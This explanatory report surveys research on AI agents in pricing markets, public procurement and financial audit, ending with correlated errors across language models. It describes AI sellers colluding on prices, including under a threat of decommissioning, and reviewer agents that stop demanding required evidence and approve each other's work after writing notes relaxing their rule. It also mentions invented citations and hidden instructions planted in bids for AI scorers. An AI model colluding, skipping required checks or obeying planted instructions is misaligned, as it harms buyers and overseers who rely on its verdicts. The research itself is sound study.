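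In a separate market where the two products differed, Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, while asking for a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference. Each variation had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. At least 96 percent of the agents' written reasoning notes discussed the opponent when they had full histories and could see the rival's prices, compared with at most 6 percent when they had summaries and the prices were hidden.

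A firm that adopts such an agent alone may make the market more competitive. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of total profit against four kinds of older learning program, mostly by undercutting them. A fast opponent can also bring down a high price. One program used its rival's prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. It priced just below a language-model agent and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

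### An auction with AI buyers

In most of these experiments, customers follow a formula and can't push back. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents on both sides, with five sellers and five buyers trading over 30 rounds. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade occurs when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so $90 was the competitive price. The sellers in the table all ran on GPT-4.1, and they could message each other in every row except the second.

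| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can exchange messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages, with an AI overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Both overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led sellers to ask for more, but the difference in trade prices is within the margin of error. Pressure to make a profit had a much clearer effect. Trade prices rose by nearly $6 when a message from the chief executive told each seller that the company would decommission it if its profit margins were too low. Adding an overseer that could punish suspicious messages did not bring prices back down. The sellers under pressure gained little from the higher prices, because buyers often refused to trade. A government that needs a road repaired by winter may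 not be able to refuse.

Prices also depended on which model the sellers used. Sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more willing to compromise than those on GPT-4.1, and their trades averaged $88.63, compared with $91.44. Trades by a mixed group of sellers averaged $89.37, but that group earned the highest total profit of the three. Mixing models can therefore keep prices near the competitive level without making sellers worse off.

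### Sealed bids for public contracts

Few experiments test language-model bidders in sealed-bid procurement. *ProcureGym* (2026) simulates China's national drug purchasing, with language models bidding for drug companies, and finds that the bids vary with each company's costs. Differences in costs make collusion harder because the companies prefer different prices, so a common high price is harder to find. In *Market-Bench* (2026), language models also submit sealed bids, but as retailers competing to buy stock, so the highest bid wins.

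AI bidders may also compete badly without colluding. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively* (2026) tested AI sellers on offers that combined price with other features. Some priced at cost, some gave up, and some adjusted poorly when buyers' preferences changed. A public buyer would get a low price from a bidder that prices at cost, at least until the firm runs out of money. If a bidder gave up, the buyer would lose some of the protection that competition provides.

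The closest model of a lowest-price tender, in *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024), uses older learning programs. Each bidder chose between a fair price and an inflated one, so the buyer overpaid only if every bidder chose the inflated price. With two equal bidders, both chose it in at most 16 percent of tenders under four of the algorithms, but in 58 percent under a fifth, called UCB. With five equal bidders, all five chose it in at most 2 percent of tenders under the four algorithms and 43 percent under UCB. When the five bidders differed in strength, UCB's figure fell to 8 percent.

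UCB is unusual because it involves no randomness. Identical copies that start alike make the same choice every time, so none ever undercuts the others and learns what it could gain. Bichler and colleagues found the same exception in their market, where two UCB sellers kept prices near the ceiling. Rival firms are unlikely to run identical copies in sync unless they buy their software from the same vendor. Sadoune and colleagues suggest the lowest-price rule works fairly well for ordinary bidders using different programs.

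The payment rule can change what the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth $1 to each. The seller received 24 cents on average in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and 95 cents in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid. In government procurement, the equivalent of the low first-price bids would be prices far above cost.

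A first-price winner saves money by bidding only just above its rival, so the programs drifted back to low bids after each experiment with a higher one. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so it has no such reason to bid less. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the revenue gap depends on specific versions of Q-learning, so the gap is a weak basis for changing how governments award contracts. The older theory of repeated auctions suggests that bidders who learn only who won can take turns winning more easily in second-price auctions, so it doesn't favour that format either.

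### Should buyers publish the losing bids?

Publishing all the bids helps losing firms and journalists check an award, but it also helps bidders monitor one another. Suppose the two road-repair firms both normally bid $100,000. If the city publishes only the winner's name, the loser can't tell whether it lost the coin toss or its rival undercut it, but if the city publishes the bids, it can. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) notes that in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where road builders ran a cartel, officials recorded every bid and bidder in summaries after opening the envelopes. A cartel could use such a record to check whether its members had bid as agreed.

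According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), some bidders in American spectrum auctions in the 1990s sent signals through the last digits of their public bids, and some punished rivals by bidding against them in other markets. The Federal Communications Commission, which ran the auctions, responded by limiting bidders to preset amounts and later by hiding their identities during the bidding. A sealed tender has only one round, but an AI agent could look for similar signals across years of published awards.

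Experiments with software conflict on whether secrecy makes bidding more competitive. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the price excess fell from 22 to 7 percent when one of two sellers could no longer see its rival's past prices. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz showed their Q-learning bidders the lowest bid that would have won, bidding became competitive again. Each program could then calculate what its other possible bids would have earned, so it stopped returning to old low bids that would now lose.

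Language models may respond to that information differently. Fish and colleagues also tested two GPT-4 bidders in a first-price auction and told them after each round what bid would have won. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits still each earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned only 0.6 percent. The first group's profits imply an average winning bid of about 77 percent of the item's value, so these bidders competed much harder than Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs had without the extra information, but not fully.

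The conflict probably comes from how the software uses the information. A simple learning algorithm uses a rival's bid to correct its estimate of its own best bid, while a language model can also use it to predict how the rival will react. If bidders for public contracts mostly use language models, the case for delaying publication of losing bids is stronger than the case for publishing them immediately. Nobody seems to have tested this in repeated public tenders, and a long delay could leave losing firms unable to challenge an unfair award.

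### Are laboratory markets too simple?

Real markets differ from these experiments in ways that could make collusion harder. Demand changes, firms have different costs, new rivals appear, and managers worry about regulators and reputation. Public contracts are also rarely identical, so a bidder may not know whether a rival with a lower bid is undercutting it or has found a cheaper way to do the work. The agents' behaviour in the experiments may only be a response to being told to maximise profit in a small, stable market.

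*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) sets out this objection and replies that collusion may be harder in simple markets than in real ones, which often have predictable seasons and the same few competitors for years. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices high even when they were instructed not to collude. This is a serious problem for a public buyer, since antitrust cases mostly depend on showing an agreement, and firms using such agents could show that they had forbidden one. The paper's reply, though, applies better to two firms that bid for the same city's road repairs every month, which is something like the laboratory market, than to firms bidding for a single large hospital.

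The same paper argues that researchers can't measure how far profits in a real market exceed the competitive level, because they don't know the demand. The petrol study suggests this is too pessimistic, because it still compared margins before and after stations appeared to adopt software. A similar study of procurement could compare tenders in which one, several or all of the regular bidders use AI, but buyers would have to record which firms use it.

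It is also unclear whether the language models learn not to compete or start out that way. When Cahyono tried to set up a pricing market and a double auction for his work on persistent collusion, he found that new agents did not behave competitively, so he couldn't tell whether collusion had persisted or the agents were continuing as they began. If an agent starts out reluctant to undercut rivals, a buyer could face high prices from the first tender, without the long period of learning that Calvano's programs needed.

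### AI between the bidder and the buyer

Bidders also compete on quality, so the buyer must judge whether a firm can deliver what its written offer, or tender, promises. Language models can draft tenders and help officials score them. Governments have so far said more about the drafting than about the scoring.

In Britain, the Cabinet Office reissued guidance on AI in procurement in February 2025. Bidders may use AI to write tenders. Buyers may ask whether they did, but should not score them higher or lower for the answer. Buyers should also expect more tenders and more questions from bidders, and check the accuracy of AI-written claims where necessary. AI could allow small firms that can't afford professional bid writers to compete. It could also overload officials, as easily produced filings overload courts, because officials must read every eligible tender.

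Some AI-written material has already failed such checks. In 2025, Poland's procurement appeals chamber ruled against a road-maintenance company that had defended its low price with tax rulings invented by an AI system. The US Government Accountability Office hears challenges from firms that lose federal contracts. In September 2025, it dismissed one from a company called Oready, which had repeatedly cited decisions that did not exist. Anyone could discover these false citations by looking them up, but a plausible, empty promise about staffing or safety is much harder to disprove before the work begins.

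Albania has gone furthest in announcing automation on the buyer's side. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system, Diella, as the minister responsible for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. The government gave few details of what the system would decide or how people would supervise it. An AI scorer can't take a bribe, but a bidder might still influence it, for example by hiding instructions in a bid, as some researchers did in manuscripts sent to AI reviewers.

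AI may also make tenders harder to tell apart, though no study seems to have measured this in public procurement. Suppose a city gives 60 points for price and 40 for quality, and judges quality from written answers. A strong contractor's answers earn 90 percent of the quality points and a weak one's earn 60 percent, so the strong firm leads by 12 points on quality. If both use AI to write their answers and earn 92 and 85 percent, the lead shrinks to 2.8 points. The weak firm can now win with a slightly lower price, although neither firm has become better at the work. An AI scorer reading the same polished answers would have the same problem. The city would learn more by checking the firms' past projects or interviewing the people who would do the job.

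## Does an AI auditor keep checking when the accounts are usually right?

A public buyer can compare competing tenders, but an auditor has only one company's version of events, and most of what a company records is correct. An audit works only if the auditor keeps asking for evidence, even though it will nearly always confirm what the company reported. With AI, each request takes less work, but an AI agent may still stop asking, and the most relevant experiment so far suggests that many would.

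### What companies and auditors have automated

CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (2026) describes how companies' use of AI has spread from routine bookkeeping to the estimates and judgements that external auditors review. Auditors can't check some of these against an invoice, such as an estimate of the share of customers who will fail to pay. Some companies also use generative tools to draft parts of their financial reports, according to members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In the same remarks, summarised by the law firm King & Spalding, they described audit firms testing all of a client's journal entries instead of a sample.

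The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, gives a longer list of AI uses in audit. It includes tools that match supporting documents to sampled transactions, check the arithmetic in financial statements, summarise minutes, translate documents and sort contracts, as well as agents that carry out some audit procedures. The list mixes current and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common the agents are. PCAOB staff earlier found generative AI mostly in administrative and research tasks, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*. The largest firms have since gone further. EY's agents already do part of its journal-entry analysis, and *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 2026) reports that PwC has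 been expanding its use of AI.

Professional guidance has begun to treat AI use by both companies and their auditors as normal. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, issued guidance in two parts, one on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and one on auditors' use of it. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the institute tells auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. An auditor who doesn't ask might use an AI tool to test an estimate without knowing that AI also wrote it.

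Nobody seems to have published a study of a single audit in which AI agents did the main work for both the company and the auditor. Available reports describe one side's tools at a time, and people still sign the accounts and the audit opinion. Automation on both sides is therefore plausible but unmeasured, and the evidence on how it might go wrong comes from guidance, simulations and tests of models.

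### Three ways AI can spoil an audit

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) was the first guidance on such tools from any audit regulator. It sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories.

- **Deficient output.** The tool gets something wrong. It may invent a fact, leave one out, distort its meaning or reason badly, and the auditor then relies on the result.
- **Misuse of output.** The tool works, but the auditor misreads what it has produced. For example, a tool might find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contracts could miss other obligations that belong in the accounts.
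- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and staff use it as instructed, but the firm's instructions fall short of auditing standards. A tool that examines every transaction may reveal less about each one than a traditional test of a sample would, and a firm could overrate that evidence.

In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, a practitioner named Clark expects addressing misuse to take firms the most work, because it requires guidance and training. The FRC repeatedly warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

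The FRC accepts that staff may review a tool's output less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and they know how to use it. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a language model summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considers a more elaborate system that might make this reading unnecessary, but doubts that current models are consistent enough.

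In the other case, a tool reads all of a company's sales contracts and looks for signs of wrongly recorded revenue, such as refund terms or contingent payments. It gives each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. The auditor also checks that the overall result fits what the audit firm knows about the company and watches for signs of a wider problem, but nobody reviews the tool's classifications one by one. This may well find more errors than an ordinary sample, since the tool reads every contract. But the audit firm relies on the tool performing as well in use as it did in testing, which is a less safe assumption if companies learn what the tool looks for.

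British accountancy bodies have also warned that a firm might rely on an AI tool to cut costs at the expense of quality. The warning appears in their draft ethics statement of June 2026, which ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* describes. Lighter review saves the firm money immediately, but the errors it misses may take years to surface.

### What the American regulator has said

The PCAOB has said a lot about AI but issued few specific rules. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind the technology and that firms needed clear principles for validating AI tools and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). A month later, acting chair George Botic credited AI with better risk assessment and more efficient testing, but worried that it could erode auditors' critical thinking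 and scepticism. He cited research including a study from MIT, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB Officials Flag Opportunities and Risks as AI and Private Equity Expand*.

The board's new chair, Jim Logothetis, is more optimistic. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that he thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* notes that he has also supported considering AI for the board's own inspections of audit firms. Recent changes to the board's standards cover technology-assisted analysis, but not AI specifically or how firms govern it. CalCPA reports that firms assume the standards allow AI as long as they validate it properly.

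Auditors have asked for more guidance. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes letters to the board in which the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a rapid-response group and the audit firm RSM asked inspectors to focus on whether auditors had used sound judgement, rather than on documentation formalities. RSM has an interest in lighter scrutiny of its paperwork, but AI strengthens its argument. An agent can write a complete-looking record of a weak check almost as easily as a record of a good one, so a complete file is now weaker evidence that anyone examined the accounts.

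### Two agents that stop asking for evidence

The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work as a safeguard. It thinks even the same model could be a useful reviewer if the prompt gave it different priorities for that role. This helps only if the reviewer keeps examining the work after repeatedly finding nothing wrong.

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang tested such reviewers in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses their game and describes how it works. In each of ten episodes, two AI agents solve separate tasks, such as analysing code or extracting records, while a log records what their tools did. They then exchange messages, and each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. As in Cahyono's experiment with paired agents, the rule requires an agent to see the other's complete log before accepting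 its work, but the log is too long to send. Logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so following the rule means rejecting every time.

An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct. It earns another 10 if the other agent judges its own work correctly. It is told to earn as many points as possible while complying with the rule. After each episode, it learns which verdicts were right and writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

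In 93.6 percent of runs across ten models, the agents started accepting each other's work without the log. This is unverified acceptance, in which a checker approves work without receiving the evidence its rule requires.

The private notes show how the habit develops. An agent first rejects work, as the rule requires, and then learns that the work was correct. After this happens a few times, it writes a note like "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then it accepts. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running on the model Qwen3.6 had written a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 64 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent after other notes. In their own runs of the same model, an agent broke the rule after rejecting, on average, two pieces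 of work that turned out to be correct.

The agents had correctly noticed that their partner was usually right. About 87 percent of the work was correct, so accepting everything produced more correct verdicts than following the rule. But the review was meant to catch the other 13 percent. Across all Luo and colleagues' runs with the untrained Qwen model, including some in which the agents could send the whole log, reviewers rejected only a quarter of the defective work.

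### Why better work makes checking harder to sustain

Luo and colleagues explain the habit of accepting work without evidence with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. A reviewer that accepts without evidence earns 10 points if the work is correct, or 10p on average, while one that rejects earns an average of 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore earns more whenever the work is right more than half the time. At 87 percent, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points, compared with 1.3 for rejecting, as the rule requires.

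A natural remedy is to penalise reviewers for accepting bad work. To analyse this, Luo and colleagues use a simpler scale, on which a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. Accepting work that turns out to be wrong costs a further penalty of L. The average scores are then

accept without evidence: p − (1 − p)(1 + L)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting has the higher average score when

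L < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The table applies this formula to work of different quality.

| Share of work that is correct | Accepting without evidence pays unless the penalty exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 87% | about 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |
| 99.9% | 1,996 |

Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the penalty needed to discourage blind acceptance. A penalty of 40 would be enough when 95 percent of the work is correct, but would fall far short if the agents doing the work improved to 99 percent. Better work therefore makes it harder to keep the reviewer checking, at least when the reviewer's reward depends on outcomes.

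The comparison between models supports this only loosely. Luo and colleagues scored ten of the original task sequences for each of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 got the most tasks right, at 91.5 percent, and both of its agents accepted without the log in 82 percent of episodes. But Gemini 3.7 Flash got only 83.5 percent right, and its agents both accepted without the log most often, in 85 percent of episodes. Gemma 4 31B got 86 percent right, and its agents did so in 14 percent. The models' accuracy varies too little to test this well, and some models evidently follow a rule more strictly than others for reasons the formula leaves out.

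The formula also leaves out the option of looking for evidence. Suppose an audit firm spends $2,000 to examine an entry properly and loses $100,000 in damages and reputation if it misses an error. If 5 percent of entries are wrong, skipping the examination costs $5,000 on average, so the examination is worthwhile. If only 1 percent are wrong, skipping costs $1,000 and the firm saves money by not looking. An AI tool that cut the cost of an examination to $200 would make it worthwhile again, until the error rate fell below 0.2 percent. Whether AI weakens or strengthens an auditor's motive to check therefore depends on whether the error rate or the cost of finding errors falls faster. Investors may want more checking than these calculations justify, because a missed error can cost them far more than it costs the auditor.

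### What carries over to a real audit

The incentive carries over most directly. An auditor who questions an entry spends time, may annoy the client, and usually hears a satisfactory explanation. If the auditor accepts a false entry, they may not find out for years, if ever. This feedback favours acceptance even more than the game does, because the agents in the game learned about every error straight away. An AI agent that keeps notes from one year's audit to the next could draw the same conclusion as the agents in the experiment. So could a developer who adjusts a tool to raise fewer queries because most of them found no error.

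The people who supervise the tool have the same incentive. If an AI tool's conclusions are right 99 percent of the time, a junior auditor who reads its sources in full will rarely find anything to report. The FRC's warnings about automation bias address this problem, but they don't give the auditor any more to gain from checking.

Each agent in the game gains when the other accepts its correct work, so the two can settle into approving each other. An audit isn't reciprocal in this way, because a company doesn't issue a verdict on its auditor's accounts, although it does choose the auditor and pay the fee. However, the habit of accepting work without the evidence doesn't seem to depend on mutual approval. Luo and colleagues trained some agents to insist on the evidence and paired each with an untrained one. The untrained agents accepted without the log in 69 percent of their verdicts, even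 though their partners almost never did the same for them. When both agents were untrained, the figure was 72.5 percent, so most of the effect seems to come from how the game scores each agent's own verdicts.

A real auditor also doesn't have to follow an impossible rule. An auditor who lacks a document can ask for it, find other evidence or decline to give a clean opinion. The agents could follow their rule only by rejecting work that was probably right, which made ignoring it easier to justify. But when Luo and colleagues let the agents send the whole log, untrained agents still accepted without the complete log in 47.5 percent of verdicts. Part of that figure reflects a strict test that counted small formatting changes as missing evidence. A more lenient test lowered it to 35 percent, which is still high for a rule the agents could have followed.

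### When honesty depends on the check

So far, p has been a fixed number, as it would be if errors were honest mistakes. But a company's accounts may be accurate partly because its managers expect someone to check them. If so, checking less would lead to more errors, and their past accuracy would be a poor guide to how much checking is safe.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model people who may misreport to gain a larger payment. One example is applicants for Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit that limits how much they may own. The agency announces what share of each kind of claim it will audit, and applicants then decide whether to tell the truth. In the model, an audit always exposes a false claim. Neither side uses AI, though Das and colleagues note that agencies could use it to choose whom to audit.

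Suppose a programme pays $1,000 to people with some savings and $2,000 to people with almost none, and anyone caught falsely claiming the larger amount owes $4,000. If the agency audits a share a of the larger claims, a false claim brings in an average of 2,000 − 4,000a dollars, compared with $1,000 for an honest claim by the same person, so lying pays whenever a is below 25 percent. If the agency audits 20 percent, a false claim is worth $1,200 and everyone entitled to $1,000 claims $2,000. If it audits 26 percent, a false claim is worth $960 and nobody lies.

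The 25 percent threshold depends on what a liar stands to gain and lose, not on how many people were honest last year. Suppose the agency audits 26 percent of the larger claims and never finds a false one. A reviewer rewarded for outcomes, like the agents in the verification game, would learn to treat the audits as wasted effort. But if the agency cut the rate to 20 percent, everyone the audits had deterred would start lying. In reality, people don't know the exact audit rate and some would never lie, so the change would be more gradual. A successful audit programme should still produce a clean record, so a clean record is a weak reason to cut the programme.

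Das and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, the agency gains no advantage by waiting for the claims to arrive and then adjusting its audit rates. One assumption is that no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. That is reasonable for a benefit programme, but a company's managers control all of its accounts, so the result may not hold for a financial audit.

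In the same model, cheaper audits and heavier penalties can only help the agency. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, a heavier penalty also raises the bribe a manager would pay the auditor. The conclusions differ because Das and colleagues assume that nobody can pay the auditor to overlook a false claim. So the benefit of cheap AI auditing depends on the auditor being independent of the company, which is one argument for having someone other than the company assign the auditor.

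### Companies that know how they will be checked

A company can adapt to how often and when its auditor checks, and to what evidence the auditor accepts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 periods. They have in mind large online platforms in the European Union, which report on their content moderation every six months. The firm and the auditor both follow fixed rules, so neither is an AI agent or learns from the other. The simulation can show which kinds of audit would catch a given misreport, but not how often real firms misreport.

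The table shows how many periods pass before the audit flags a figure that the firm has overstated by five percentage points.

| Audit policy | Firm overstates every time | Firm knows the audit dates in advance | Firm reports on a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never flagged | Never flagged |
| An audit every third period | 2.0 | Never flagged | Never flagged |
| Four audits on random but published dates | 1.3 | Never flagged | Never flagged |
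| Every third period, with a minimum sample size | 2.0 | Never flagged | 2.0 |
| Few audits at first, then constant ones after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never flagged | Never flagged |

All five policies catch a firm that always overstates its figure, but none catches a firm that knows the audit dates and reports accurately on them. Even the policy that responds to suspicious results fails, because the audits of this firm never produce any. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates private, the audit flagged both a firm that always overstated its figure and one that guessed the dates in all 30 simulations, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 periods respectively. Neither firm was trying to find the best response to a secret schedule, so one that did might avoid detection for longer.

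The small sample makes an overstatement hard to detect because the auditor has to allow for chance. With 1,000 records and a true figure near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 3 points, so an overstatement of 5 points stands out. With 100 records, the margin is nearly 10 points and the overstatement falls within it. Requiring at least 500 records solves this, but it also flags honest firms that have few records. Tests that cover all of a company's journal entries would presumably avoid this problem, but they can't reveal a liability that the company never recorded.

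Guarding against false alarms can also delay detection. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, each audit wrongly flagged an honest firm about 5 percent of the time. Over four audits, an honest firm would therefore have a nearly one in five chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold cut that chance to 6.5 percent or less, but audits every third period then took 4.2 periods instead of 2.7 to flag a firm that always chose the most flattering of several estimates.

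Auditing standards tell auditors to make some of their tests unpredictable. AI tools could make this easier, because software can easily draw a new selection of entries for every audit. But firms also have good reasons to standardise. In the FRC's contract example, auditors must use prewritten prompts from a central library because specialists have tested them. A company that goes through several audits with the same tool will see which contracts the auditor asks about, and an AI agent preparing its records might notice the pattern more readily than a person would. The tool would then work less well on that company than it did in testing, even if its software had not changed.

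### Can language models recognise a misleading account?

An auditor who keeps checking must also be able to recognise what is wrong. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from enforcement cases against 84 companies. The correct answers come from what the US Securities and Exchange Commission published about each company's wrongdoing. It tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Only the checker is automated here, because the companies published their accounts without knowing that a model would read them.

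In one task, models judged whether passages in which managers discussed their company's results were misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, but the best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen set to reason before answering, flagged 24.5 percent of them, and GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1 percent. However, the models saw only the passage, and a passage can mislead by leaving out something that no reader could infer from it. A human auditor given only the same passage might not do much better.

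Another task gave the models more evidence. They received the original figures, the corrected ones and the managers' explanation of the company's results, and decided whether the explanation was correct. Every model got at least 97 percent right, but all 34 explanations were misleading, so a model that called every explanation misleading would have scored 100 percent. Still, the same models that flagged few of the passages flagged nearly all the explanations once they could see corrected figures, which suggests that the evidence a model receives matters a great deal. An auditor, however, never starts with the corrected figures and has to work them out by asking for records.

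The models also had to sort descriptions of misconduct into five types, such as recording revenue too early or putting off expenses. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52 percent correct, compared with 37 percent for always choosing the most common type. Some cases involved several kinds of misconduct, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the fraud. Newer models may do better on all three tasks.

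The most important missing number is how often these models would flag an honest passage. Suppose that 1 in 100 passages is misleading, and that a model flags all of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. Among 10,000 passages, it would flag 100 misleading ones and 495 honest ones, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. If it caught only 24.5 percent of the misleading passages, as the best model did, about 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong. An auditor who followed up every flag would get much the same feedback as the agents in the verification game, whose rejections usually turned out to be wrong.

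## What is lost when both sides rely on the same model or vendor?

An auditor can follow up every passage its AI tool flags and still miss an error the tool doesn't detect. If the company prepared its accounts with the same AI model, the auditor is relying on the model that made the error to find it. The two sides' opposed interests don't protect against such correlated errors.

### How often both sides miss the same mistake

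Suppose a hospital's AI agent misreads 10 percent of medical records and an insurer's agent also misreads 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same record 1 percent of the time, so the insurer's agent catches nine in ten of the hospital's mistakes. If their mistakes tend to fall on the same records, it catches fewer. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between the errors, the two err together at a rate of

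p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When both error rates are 10 percent, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09r. At r = 0.6, both agents misread the same record 6.4 percent of the time, and the insurer's agent catches only 36 percent of the hospital's mistakes. If both agents improved until they misread 5 percent of records, with r still at 0.6, the joint rate would fall to 3.1 percent, but the insurer's agent would still catch only 38 percent of the hospital's mistakes.

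### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points, and about 7 on a second leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more. The paper's regression implies that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time when both were wrong.

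These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not values of r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly for nine models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average was 0.39, which would give a joint rate of 4.5 percent in the hospital example. Kohli calculates that the nine models' opinions were worth about two independent ones.

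Two other studies compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on a mixture of questions and on a harder set. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true. The table applies the correlations they found to the hospital example.

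| Test | Same family: r | Same family: both err | Different families: r | Different families: both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 4.6% | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 4.2% | 0.26 | 3.3% |

Using a model from a different family helps a little if it is equally accurate. If the insurer replaced its agent with one from another family that misread 15 percent of records, the joint error rate at r = 0.26 would be 4.3 percent, no better than before. Gorbett and colleagues also found little difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. When they used one method to read judgements from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often than pairs from one family (8.9 against 9.8 percent).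 With another method, pairs from different families did so slightly more often (8.9 against 8.4 percent).

Running the same model on both sides is probably much worse than using two related ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models. Errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from other pairs. These correlations concern the size of an error, not whether an answer was wrong, so they can't be used in the formula above.

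How independent two models are also depends on the task. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74. On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between models from the same two developers was 0.12. A court or regulator would therefore have to test the models on its own kind of case rather than rely on a published figure.

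Models also share mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model answered correctly on 98 percent. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give, whereas in court a side that knows the right statute can show it to the judge and win, however many opponents are mistaken. With only two sides, though, it is much less likely that one will know the statute than with 15 models.

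A developer's name is a poor guide to which models will differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' answers to everyday prompts had in common by compressing them together, as in a zip file. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for having less in common gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' answers, so an outsider could use it on commercial products.

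An outsider can also find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, the researchers detected between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers this way. The method can't detect errors that both models make consistently, which are the ones most likely to remain uncorrected after a dispute.

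### Do models favour AI-written text?

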